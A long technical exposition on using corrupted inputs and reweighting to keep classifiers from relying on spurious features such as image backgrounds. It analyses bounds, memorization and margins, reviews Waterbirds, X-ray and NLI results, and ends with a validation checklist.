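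### Why the bound can mislead

Suppose both kinds of bird are equally common, 90% appear on the matching background, and every photograph clearly shows its background. Compare a corruption that erases everything with three that keep only the background and report it wrongly in some share of cases:

| Corruption | m | ε | Bound | True distance | Weight on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
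| Erases everything | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Keeps the background, 10% wrong | 4.02 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Keeps the background, 1% wrong | 6.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Keeps the background, never wrong | 7.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

With everything erased, the biased model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so m is 2. A prediction from the background would be 0.9 or 0.1, so the gap is 0.4 in either case. Every weight is 1, so the four groups keep their training probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Each group would have a probability of 0.25 under p_⊥, a difference of 0.2, so the distance summed over the four groups is 0.8.

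With 10% errors, the reported background matches the label in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The biased model therefore gives the true label a probability of 0.82 or 0.18. After weighting, each matching group has a probability of about 0.37 and each of the others about 0.13, which gives a distance of 0.49.

The bound rises from 0.8 to 0.97 between these two corruptions, even though the true distance falls by more than a third. All of the slack comes from the fourth step of the proof, since the expression in the third step already equals 0.49. A more informative corruption raises m by making the biased model more confident, and m is largest for the perfect corruption, so a small m does not indicate a good corruption.

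The remaining error directly affects predictions. In the earlier example of a duck pasted onto a forest, the bird alone gives odds of three to one for "waterbird". The forest divides those odds by nine in the original training data and by 2.9 after weighting with the 10% corruption. The best predictor for the weighted data now narrowly predicts "waterbird", but it would still misclassify a slightly less distinct duck.

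Developers cannot calculate m × ε without nuisance labels, because ε contains p_tr(y | z) and both averages are taken under p_⊥. They can bound m, which is at most the largest value of 1/p_tr(y | T(x)), but they have no comparable check on ε.

The biased model's accuracy doesn't show whether its weights will help, either. A corruption might destroy the background but leave one clue from the bird, such as its beak, which indicates the right label 82% of the time regardless of the background. The biased model would then be exactly as accurate and as confident on the training data as the one with 10% errors about the background. But its ε would be 0.51, and its weights would have the opposite of the intended effect. In the weighted data, the beak would match the label only half the time, while the background would still match it 90% of the time. The second model would learn to ignore the beak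 and keep using the background, which is worse than ordinary training.

### Semantic features that leak into the weights

The beak example follows from a general property of exact weights, which make the label independent of T(x), whatever T(x) contains. In the extreme case, the biased model sees the intact image, so T(x) = x and

p_T(y, x) = p_tr(x) p_tr(y | x) × p(y)/p_tr(y | x) = p(y) p_tr(x)

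The label is now independent of the whole image, so the best possible classifier can only predict the label frequencies. This calculation assumes that every label is possible for every image. If the biased model is always certain of the right label, for example because it has memorized the labels, it corrects nothing.

Puli, Joshi and colleagues compared biased models for NuRD on the flipped version of Waterbirds. With a biased model trained on intact images, NuRD's test accuracy was below 70%, close to the 68% of ordinary training. With one trained on images cut into squares smaller than 28 pixels and shuffled, it reached nearly 87%. The weights from intact images therefore corrected almost nothing, though they did not erase the signal as exact weights would have.

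Milder leakage did less damage in this dataset. The leakage test showed that squares of 56 pixels still reveal a lot about the bird, yet the final model reached 84.9% with them, compared with 86.9% with squares of 14 pixels. The background may be so easy to recognize that the biased model gains little from the remaining traces of the bird. Leakage should matter more when the nuisance is weak or hard to detect.

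Leakage affects Just Train Twice differently. If the first model partly recognizes birds, its mistakes include images of birds that are unusual or hard to see. Repeating those images changes how semantic features relate to the label in the training data.

Including too many ordinary images among the upweighted ones may be a smaller problem. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as actually break the pairing, and rebalancing with those flags still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. This is plausible because, if the flagged set contains every unaligned image and as many aligned ones, giving it half the total weight puts a quarter of the weight on unaligned images, compared with 5% before. However, the accuracy gain comes from a single training run on one dataset.

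Weights for individual images can also handle backgrounds that fit neither category. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* found that its method kept fairly high weights on images near the boundary between land and water, even when they counted as aligned. A biased model that gives probabilities has the same advantage. If it gives both classes similar probabilities for an image of a muddy shore, the image gets a weight near 1, whereas a group method must label the shore as either land or water.

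### What the optimality guarantee still covers

Puli, Joshi and colleagues use the same argument to justify dropping NuRD's penalty and to conclude that the classifier trained on the weighted data is optimal however the nuisance and label are related in the test data.

That conclusion needs more than the argument provides. T(x) adds nothing to the intact image for any corruption, good or bad, including no corruption at all. What the argument directly guarantees is good performance on a different family of distributions:

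p_D(y, x) = p(y) × [p_D(t | y) p(x | y, t), averaged over the corruption's outcomes t]

In this family, only the relation between the label and the *corrupted image* varies. The guarantee is useful only to the extent that this family includes the settings where people will use the classifier.

If T(x) is always blank, the family contains only the training distribution. The guarantee is then only that ordinary training is optimal on that distribution, which does not help with a flipped background. If T(x) is the intact image, the family allows any relation between images and labels, so no classifier can be sure of doing better than predicting from the label frequencies.

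When the corruption meets both requirements, p_T equals p_⊥, and the original guarantee applies if the semantic features can be recovered from the input. If the corruption is imperfect, the bound on the L1 distance limits the loss in accuracy under p_⊥, but the test data may be further from p_T than p_⊥ is, as in the flipped version of Waterbirds.

### Too few examples that break the pairing

Suppose the weights are exact, the two labels are equally common, and a share a of each class appears on the matching background. Aligned examples then have weight 0.5/a and the others 0.5/(1 − a). The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.25/[a(1 − a)], so the effective sample size, as a share of the data, is

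1 / (average squared weight) = 4a(1 − a)

| Share on the matching background | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

Weighting can reduce the effective sample size proportionally more within one class than across the whole dataset. In the original Waterbirds training set, exact weights give the 4,795 images an effective sample size of about 1,190. The 1,113 waterbirds alone have an effective sample size of about 100, because the 56 on land account for three quarters of the class's total weight.

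An imperfect corruption reduces this problem by correcting less. If the background is reported wrongly in 10% of cases, the effective share at 90% alignment is 59% rather than 36%. A partial correction could therefore produce a better classifier than the exact one when unaligned examples are very rare. More training data with the same pairing also helps because it adds unaligned examples, but at 99% alignment only one new image in a hundred is unaligned.

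### Networks that fit every training example

Weighting increases the loss from mistakes on rare examples. A large network can avoid the mistakes by memorizing those examples, and the weighted loss then no longer pushes it to stop using the nuisance.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues demonstrated this with exact group weights in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair, which is correlated with gender. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst test group. Wider networks classified every training image correctly, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training image had errors of at least 42.4%. Average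 accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

In a simulation with 3,000 examples, large model size was harmful only when combined with a strong spurious correlation. With that correlation present, larger models again had higher worst-group error, about 55% compared with 28.5% for the best small model. The largest models did best when the spurious feature was replaced with noise, or when both combinations of label and nuisance were equally common.

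*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using an ordinary linear classifier whose inputs contain a reliable feature, a larger spurious one and random details unique to each example. Without the random details, the classifier first learns the spurious feature, but eventually switches to the reliable one to fit the examples that the spurious feature misclassifies. With enough random details, it uses them to memorize those examples and never switches.

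The usual training loss also explains why the weights themselves stop mattering. Let u be the margin, meaning the classifier's score for an example, counted as positive when the answer is right. For large u, the loss is close to e^(−u). Multiplying it by a weight of nine gives

9 × e^(−u) = e^(−(u − 2.2))

A ninefold weight is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by 2.2. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores. When the margins reach 100, a difference of 2.2 hardly matters. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) describes how linear classifiers approach, in the limit, the one with the widest margin, which does not depend on the weights. Earlier work that it cites extends the result to multilayer networks that can separate the training data.

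Product of experts has the same weakness. With two labels, adding the biased model's log probabilities to the scores shifts each margin by a fixed amount, and this shift becomes negligible as the scores grow.

### Why the widest margin can favour the nuisance

If the widest-margin classifier used only semantic features, it would not matter that the weights have no effect. The two-feature model at the beginning explained why it may prefer a larger shortcut when both features always agree with the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that the preference can survive when some training examples contradict the shortcut. Their inputs have the form

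x = (B × z, y, random noise)

The label y is 1 or −1, and z equals y in 90% of training examples but 10% of test examples. The second coordinate is the label itself, so a classifier using only that coordinate would make no errors. With B = 10, 300 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, a linear classifier reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% test accuracy, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where z equals y and about 30% of the others.

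The widest-margin classifier is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. With 100 examples, 10 of them unaligned, B = 10 and 4,000 noise coordinates, a weight of 1 on the reliable coordinate alone meets this requirement, and the squared weights sum to 1.

Suppose a classifier has a weight of 0.15 on the shortcut coordinate. Aligned examples then have a margin of about 1.5, and unaligned ones have −1.5. To correct the unaligned examples, the noise weights can be 0.00075 times the sum of those examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each unaligned example contains its own noise vector, so this adds about 3 to its margin and brings it to 1.5. The aligned examples have unrelated noise, so their margins change by only about 0.15. The total squared size of the weights is 0.045, with 0.0225 from the shortcut and 0.0225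 from the noise.

This classifier fits all the training data, and the squared size of its weights is less than a twentieth of the reliable classifier's. The widest-margin classifier's weights can be no larger, so its weight on the reliable feature is at most 0.21. On a new unaligned example, the memorized noise is useless, and the shortcut determines the answer.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* proves that the shortcut outweighs the reliable feature when the shortcut is large enough, few enough training examples contradict it, and there are enough noise coordinates. This can happen even with fewer coordinates than examples, so a modest number of parameters is not enough to prevent it.

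The paper proposes training for equal margins instead of wide ones. In its linear example with fewer coordinates than examples, only the reliable feature can give every example the same margin. Four modified losses encourage equal margins by penalizing scores that grow too large. In the table, ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) is the ordinary loss, f is the score, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and τ, c and λ are settings. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds, with and without group labels in the validation data.

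| Method | Loss | With group labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ℓ(u) | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Damping | ℓ(u × [1 − σ(u/τ)]) | 78.6% | 74.8% |
| Stitching | ℓ(u) up to u = c, then ℓ(2c − u) | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Logarithmic penalty | ℓ(u) + λ log(1 + f²) | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(u) + λf² | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Weighted ℓ(u) | 71.7% | 71.7% |

The damped loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28τ. The paper gives this margin as 0.278τ, which is actually the largest value of the damped score.

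All four losses improved on ordinary training without using a biased model. But each result comes from two training runs, and the 71.7% for Just Train Twice is far below the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the modified losses than against Just Train Twice.

Controlling margins does not remove every reason to use a nuisance. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse data that form clusters of different sizes, where the aligned groups are the large clusters. They show that a very strong spectral-decoupling penalty leads to the same decision boundary as training with squared error, and that this boundary still favours the large clusters. If each cluster's average lies in its own direction at distance 1 from the origin, the classifier's weight for a cluster with share π and variance σ² (here a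 variance, not the function above) is

π / (σ² + π)

With a variance of 0.5, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one holding 5% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are almost equal. This is consistent with the theorem about equal margins, which assumes a noiseless reliable feature. Real semantic features vary from image to image, so the less favourable analysis may be closer to practice.

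Both analyses mainly cover linear models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a nonlinear case in which the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs. The spurious feature competes with the real signal during training and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is at its maximum, the spurious feature always dominates.

### When fitting everything rules out robustness

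One might hope to find a better training rule that still fits every example. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some problems no such rule exists. Their inputs are

x = y × μ_c + θ × y × μ_s + noise

The vector μ_c is the reliable signal and μ_s the spurious one. The number θ, between −1 and 1, determines how the spurious signal relates to the label in a given setting. The training data come from two settings, and each example is marked with the setting it came from.

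In high dimensions, any part of a classifier that is unrelated to the training examples has almost no effect on new data, so the useful part must be a combination of those examples. Wald and colleagues show that if such a combination fits all of them with a positive margin, however small, it can be forced to respond to the spurious signal μ_s at least as strongly as to μ_c. At θ = −1, the spurious signal then cancels or outweighs the other, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

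The theorem covers every learning rule that fits the data in this way, including rules with weights or penalties. The classifier μ_c fits everything and ignores μ_s, but the data do not contain enough information to find it among the other classifiers.

A procedure that does not have to fit all the training data succeeds on the same problem. It trains one classifier per setting on half the data, then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining them, requiring the combined classifier to behave alike in both settings. This second step cannot memorize the data because it chooses only two numbers. If θ is 1 in one setting and −0.5 in the other, weights in the ratio 1:2 cancel the spurious signal, since 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0.

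On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues trained a linear classifier with a penalty on the difference between the share of waterbirds it missed on water and the share it missed on land. The penalty worked with few image features but stopped working at about 1,000, where the classifier began to fit all its training data. The two-stage procedure reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

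These proofs show that a better corruption will not reliably fix a second model that memorizes its exceptions. They concern constructed linear problems, so they do not establish that every large network trained with corruptions will fail.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to use the early stopping and parameter penalties described earlier to keep the second model from fitting everything. High learning rates may also help, because they make training too unstable to keep widening the margins. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* reports that changing only the learning rate and the parameter penalty improved ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points.

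Choosing these settings by performance on data from the training distribution can undo the benefit. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss on such data, so the setting with the lowest loss may produce the model that relies most on the spurious feature.

Developers can also remove aligned examples instead of giving them less weight, since even an example with a small weight still constrains the widest-margin classifier. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that removal worked much better than weighting for large models, even when it left less than 5% of the data. With a corruption, developers can keep each image in the training set with a probability proportional to its weight. At 90% alignment, this keeps about 20 of every 100 images, fewer than the effective sample size of 36 under weighting.

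Weighting is the better choice when the second model cannot fit everything, but the usual weights may then be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse a linear classifier with squared error, fitted to two classes of unequal size, as in last-layer retraining. Let π be the share of the rarer class and d/n the number of features per example. To make both classes equally accurate, the rarer one needs the relative weight

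(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × (d/n) / (2π − d/n)

The first term is the usual weight, which is enough only with unlimited data. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the examples and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. When the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the weight of 7 gives an error of 5.5% in each class, compared with 9.1% after removing examples. When d/n reaches 2π, or 0.4 in this example, no finite weight makes the errors equal. The analysis covers rare classes rather than rare combinations of label and nuisance, but it suggests that even exact nuisance weights can correct too little in a finite sample.

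Another option is a loss that falls more slowly than the usual one. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* studies losses that shrink like 1/u^α when the margin u is large. A ninefold weight then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 9^(1/α), which is three when α is 2. The weights keep their influence because a factor of three matters as much when the margins are 100 as when they are 1, while a fixed shift of 2.2 matters less as the margins grow.

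Cross-fitting can make an ordinary model more useful as the biased model. Bayat and colleagues cross-fit with two halves of the data and add the logarithms of the adjusted probabilities to the final model's scores. Mathematically, this is product of experts with a biased model trained on intact images. The method reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without any group labels, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. On CivilComments, where a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, the improvement was only from 67.2% to 68.1%. They still have to stop training early, because the added term loses its effect once the scores are large.

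## How well corruption-based adjustment has worked

In a 2024 paper in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, Puli, Joshi and colleagues tested corruptions with all four methods on photographs, X-rays and pairs of sentences. The corruption-based versions of the methods used no nuisance labels in training, and most beat ordinary training, by a wide margin on images and by a few points on text. But the researchers chose the settings using validation data that included nuisance information, so the results are weaker evidence for people who have no such data.

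### NuRD on photographs, X-rays and digits

For Waterbirds, they used the 90% version, with 3,020 images for training, 756 for validation and 800 for testing. For X-rays, the task was to detect an enlarged heart. They combined two public collections from different hospitals, MIMIC and CheXpert, so that 90% of the enlarged hearts in training came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. The test set reversed this pairing. They used 18,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They avoided NuRD's earlier pneumonia task because accuracy on it was poor even when the hospital was known, so the results may not carry over to diseases that are harder to see.

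The biased model and the second model were both ResNet-18 networks (smaller versions of ResNet-50) with two extra layers. The researchers weighted the validation images to make label and nuisance independent, then chose the strength of each corruption that gave the highest average validation accuracy over ten runs. The table shows mean test accuracy and its standard error over ten runs.

| Input to the biased model | Waterbirds | Enlarged heart |
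|---|---|---|
| Recorded nuisance | 87.2 ± 1.0% | 81.7 ± 0.3% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9 ± 1.2% | 77.0 ± 1.2% |
| Masked centre | 86.9 ± 1.7% | 78.7 ± 0.3% |
| Frequency filter | 83.5 ± 1.1% | 76.0 ± 0.6% |
| Intensity filter | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 71.0 ± 1.0% |
| Random crop (control) | 73.7 ± 2.0% | 59.9 ± 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise (control) | 82.0 ± 2.6% | 69.0 ± 1.9% |
| No biased model (ordinary training) | 68.0 ± 1.9% | 65.3 ± 1.1% |

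On Waterbirds, three corruptions scored within 0.3 points of the version with background labels. The standard errors are too large to rank the four versions, and their true scores could differ by two or three points. The gain of about 19 points over ordinary training is far too large to be chance.

On X-rays, knowing the hospital raised accuracy by 16.4 points, and the mask, the best corruption, raised it by 13.4. This three-point gap is large compared with the variation between runs. Puli, Joshi and colleagues ran the leakage test only on Waterbirds, so it is unclear whether the mask removed some information about the hospital or left some information about the heart. All ten runs also used the same 1,000 test images, so the standard errors omit the uncertainty from sampling those images, which is about 1.3 points for an accuracy near 80%.

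Masking also worked when the nuisance had many parts. In the example with a handwritten digit surrounded by coloured squares, the digit matches the label 75% of the time, so a classifier that used the digit perfectly would score 75%. In training, each square's colour corresponds to the digit 90% of the time, but the colours are random in the validation and test data. Ordinary training scored 51.7%, barely better than guessing. NuRD scored 71.1% when the mask covered only the digit, and 70.3% with a mask twice as wide, which also hid some of the squares.

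### Just Train Twice on Waterbirds

The Just Train Twice experiments used the original Waterbirds data, a ResNet-50 and the training settings of Liu and colleagues. The corruption strength and the point at which to stop training were chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. Puli, Joshi and colleagues also built a version of the dataset in which only 75% of the birds appear on the matching background.

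| Input to the first model | Worst group, usual pairing | Worst group, 75% pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 86.5% | 78.6% |
| Shuffled patches | 89.0% | 84.6% |
| Masked centre | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Frequency filter | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| Intensity filter | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Random crop (control) | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Gaussian noise (control) | 71.0% | 75.9% |
| No first model (ordinary training) | 72.0% | 76.1% |

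With the usual pairing, corruptions raised the original method's score by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The paper gives no spread for these results. Each group of waterbirds in the test set has about 640 images, so an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 1.3 points before counting variation between training runs. The evidence for a real gain is strongest for patch shuffling, because all four patch sizes scored between 88.9% and 89.3%.

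The gains were larger with the weaker pairing, ranging from 4.4 to 6.6 points. There, the background predicts the label less well than the bird does, so an ordinary first model relies more on the bird and its mistakes are less informative about the background. A first model trained only on corrupted images can use little besides the background. This is the clearest evidence that knowledge of the semantic features can replace the assumption that ordinary training finds the nuisance.

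### Random cropping and Gaussian noise as controls

The two control transformations test whether a second model improves simply because the biased model is weak, whatever makes it weak. A random crop keeps at least 8% of the image, from a random position, so it often keeps the bird or the heart. As expected, cropping helped much less than the corruptions. On X-rays it was 5 points worse than ordinary training, which is consistent with the damage that leaked semantic features can do. NuRD also gained almost nothing from a biased model trained on intact images.

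Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel, did surprisingly well with NuRD on Waterbirds. The strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 2 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, worked best, with 83.9% accuracy. Puli, Joshi and colleagues attribute this to noise hiding a small bird more than a large background, as described earlier. Noise is therefore a poor control for images with widespread nuisances.

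Noise was much less useful elsewhere. On X-rays it added under four points. On the bird images, three of the four noise levels gave Just Train Twice a worst-group accuracy of 0%. One possible cause is that the noise hid so much of each image that the first model classified every bird as a landbird. The error set would then contain all 1,113 waterbirds. Repeated 100 times, they would outnumber the landbirds by 30 to one, and the second model could learn to predict "waterbird" almost every time.

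The paper's figures for noise on Waterbirds do not quite agree. The main results give 82.0%, which does not appear in the full list of results by noise level (75.8%, 74.1%, 78.0% and 83.9%). According to the text, noise closes 80% of the gap between ordinary training and known backgrounds, but 82.0% would close 73% and 83.9% would close 83%. Ordinary training on Waterbirds scores 68.0% in the tables and 69.2% in a caption. The mask's standard error is 1.7 in one table and 1.1 in another. An appendix gives the original pairing as 93%, but the group counts give 95%. A caption lists intensity filtering on X-rays as an exception that fails to beat the baselines, although its 71.0% is above all of them. These small mismatches do not affect which corruptions beat ordinary training.

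### Natural language inference

For language, Puli, Joshi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, a collection of about 392,000 sentence pairs, and tested it on the 30,000 pairs in HANS. HANS distinguishes only between hypotheses that follow from the premise and those that do not, so guessing gives 50%. They used 1,000 examples from the HANS training set to set the length of the shuffled runs at three words. The table shows means and standard deviations over four training runs. Ordinary training scored 63.6 ± 1.1%.

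| Method | Known shortcuts | Shuffled runs of three words | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 66.3 ± 0.6% | 66.7 ± 1.5% | 64.5 ± 1.9% |
| Debiased focal loss | 69.3 ± 0.2% | 68.4 ± 1.5% | 65.2 ± 0.7% |

Shuffling added 3.1 points with product of experts and 4.8 with debiased focal loss. Premise masking added much less, because HANS tests for reliance on shortcuts such as word overlap, which masking the premise removes.

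Known shortcuts improved on their baseline more than shuffling did with both product of experts and debiased focal loss, although the final scores appear to match. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported the known-shortcut figures, and their own ordinary model scored 61.9%. Relative to that baseline, known shortcuts added 4.4 points with product of experts and 7.4 with debiased focal loss.

The improvement on HANS did not carry over well to other tests. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) consists of three rounds of examples that people wrote to fool strong models. Shuffling raised accuracy from 23.1% to at most 24.9% in the first round, and by about one point or less in the others. Three of these gains were statistically significant, but every model still scored below the roughly 33% expected from guessing randomly among the task's three labels.

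On counterfactual data, where people had edited one sentence of each pair to change the label, ordinary training averaged 68.8% and product of experts with shuffling scored 68.4%. Debiased focal loss with shuffling scored only 65.5%, although it had been the best corruption-based version on HANS. Shuffling runs of three words preserves some of the sentence's meaning, so the second model may have learned to rely less on useful evidence.

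In this task, Just Train Twice targeted a different correlation, the tendency of hypotheses with negation words to be contradictions. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with intact sentences, 72.1% with premise masking and 74.3% with single words shuffled, compared with 67.9% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 82.4% to about 80% with either corruption. The gain over the original method is uncertain because Liu and colleagues had reported 72.6% for it, which is higher than the results for premise masking and for shuffling at two of the four word-sequence lengths. The corrupted versions were also tuned over two training lengths for the first model, while the original method used one.

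### Choosing settings without nuisance labels

All these experiments needed some information about the nuisance to choose settings. This information is sometimes easy to get, since a program can detect negation words and many hospitals know where their X-rays came from. But someone who uses corruptions because they don't know what the nuisance is may not have this information.

Ordinary validation data are a poor substitute, because models can score well on them by using the nuisance. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The same change reduced the worst-group accuracy of Learning from Failure, which also trains a second model to correct a biased one, from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds.

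The criterion used to select a model can matter more than the debiasing method. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, trained networks to find tumours in small pieces of microscope images. The amount of tissue was the nuisance variable, and they defined "a lot of tissue" in two ways. Choosing the ordinary model by worst-group accuracy instead of class-balanced accuracy raised its worst-group accuracy from 63.8% to 73.5% under one definition and from 48.9% to 69.5% under the other. Their debiasing method, which did not use corruptions, added about seven more points in each case.

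The corruption's strength, at least, may not need careful tuning. The ranges below cover all the strengths that Puli, Joshi and colleagues tested.

| Corruption | NuRD, Waterbirds | NuRD, enlarged heart | Just Train Twice, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 82.5–86.9% | 74.3–77.0% | 88.9–89.3% |
| Masked centre | 86.2–86.9% | 73.6–78.7% | 86.2–88.2% |
| Frequency filter | 80.3–83.8% | 71.3–76.0% | 82.5–87.2% |
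| Intensity filter | 81.2–86.9% | 57.1–71.0% | 69.1–87.0% |
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |

In all three experiments, every tested patch or mask size beat ordinary training, so even a blind choice among them would have helped. However, the Just Train Twice results also depend on a learning rate, a parameter penalty and a repetition factor that Liu and colleagues had tuned with group labels. Puli, Joshi and colleagues did not test choosing every setting without group labels.

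One possible substitute is to weight the validation data by p(y)/p(y | T(x)), using the biased model to estimate p(y | T(x)). If the corruption is good, the weighted accuracy approximates accuracy under the nuisance-randomized distribution, and developers can use it to choose learning rates or stopping times. They cannot use it to choose between corruptions, because each corruption produces different weights. For example, a corruption that blanks the whole image gives every example a weight of 1, so the ordinary Waterbirds model would keep its validation accuracy of about 91% and look better than a model that had learned to ignore the background.

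Garg and colleagues take a related approach, tuning their method on a pseudo worst-group accuracy. Another option is to fix the length of training in advance, as *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) did on BAR, an image dataset with no validation set. It still had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods it compared. These results suggest that selection without nuisance labels is possible, but neither involves semantic corruptions.

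A few labels don't always solve the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used validation sets with only two images in some groups, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some methods then did better with flawed, automatically generated group labels than with the true ones, which the study attributes to unreliable model selection.

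### Replications and larger pretrained models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or a test of the whole procedure with current large models. The closest recent work uses only part of the procedure. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* builds on a hypothesis-only model, which amounts to masking the premise.

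*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* also alters inputs to find examples that break the pairing, but it does not train a model on the altered inputs. It feeds them to a fully trained ordinary model and flags the examples whose predictions change, on the theory that predictions on memorized exceptions change more easily. This requires no group labels and no choice of when to stop training the first model. On Waterbirds, rebalancing with these flags gave a worst-group accuracy five points below the 85.8% reached with the true groups.

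In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on corrupted sentence pairs without training them on the task. On MNLI, the four models with downloadable parameters kept 32–52% of their above-chance accuracy after word shuffling. On ANLI, which was designed to exclude such shortcuts, they kept at most 27% in any round. These results suggest that larger models can still use shortcuts that remain in corrupted text.

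But larger models can also recover the right answer from what they already know. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions. The language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, even though a simple classifier could not predict the answers from the questions' wording. If a biased model likewise used medical knowledge to answer after premise masking, the second model would learn to avoid correct answers that the first had found easy. A smaller biased model with less knowledge might be safer.

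The language models' answers also shifted when the input was corrupted. When the nouns were removed, one model gave the same answer to at least 96% of the MNLI pairs. Based on those answers, Just Train Twice would wrongly treat most examples with any other label as exceptions. It is therefore better to train the biased model on corrupted inputs, so that it can adapt to them, than just to prompt an existing model.

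Much of the recent work on large image models instead edits the features of a frozen network. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested several such methods on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are nuisances. A plain linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. Three methods that asked a language model to name the nuisances scored between 3.2% and 11.3%. Giving two of them the true nuisances raised their scores to only 17.7% and 21.0%. An adjustment can therefore do harm when there are two nuisances at once. It is an open question how semantic corruptions would do on this benchmark.

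### A checklist for validation

1. Record the suspected nuisances for a sample of examples, and search deliberately for rare combinations. With a 95% pairing, 400 random images include only about 20 that break it. The biased model's mistakes are a good place to look, but include random examples too, because its mistakes cannot reveal a nuisance that the corruption destroyed.
2. Collect enough examples of each combination. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 28 points with two examples, 8 with 25, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400.
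3. Check the class labels in this sample. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, adding 30% label noise to the reference images reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.9% to 82.5%.
4. Use one part of the sample to choose settings and a separate part to measure the final accuracy.
5. Tune an ordinary model, and the same method without a corruption, with equal effort and the same selection rule. Keep the ordinary model if the adjustment does not beat it.
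6. Repeat the training several times, and report the spread, the average accuracy and the accuracy of every group.
7. Test the final model on data from a source that played no part in training or selection, preferably with different nuisances. A gain on one challenge set may come with a loss on another, as it did with HANS and the counterfactual data.
8. If no nuisance labels are available, fix the corruption and its strength in advance from knowledge of the task. Treat the model's robustness as unproven until data from another setting can test it.

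## Using corrupted inputs directly in the loss or at prediction time

Developers can also use corrupted inputs without training a biased model. They can add these inputs to the training loss as examples the model must treat differently from real inputs, or compare the model's outputs on intact and corrupted inputs at prediction time. Both approaches are simpler than reweighting, but neither has a comparable guarantee when the relation between nuisance and label changes.

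### Negative examples for an image generator

Sinha and colleagues first used negative augmentation in generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator produces images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. Sinha and colleagues change only the fakes, which they draw from the mixture

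λG + (1 − λ)P̄

where G is the generator's distribution, P̄ is the distribution of corrupted photographs and λ is the generator's share of the fakes.

They prove that, with unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the best generator still reproduces the real distribution exactly, provided no corrupted photograph could also be a real one. The generator cannot remove the corrupted images from the mixture, so it still does best by making its own share match the real images. The ideal discriminator then assigns real images a probability of 1/(1 + λ) of being real and corrupted images a probability of zero.

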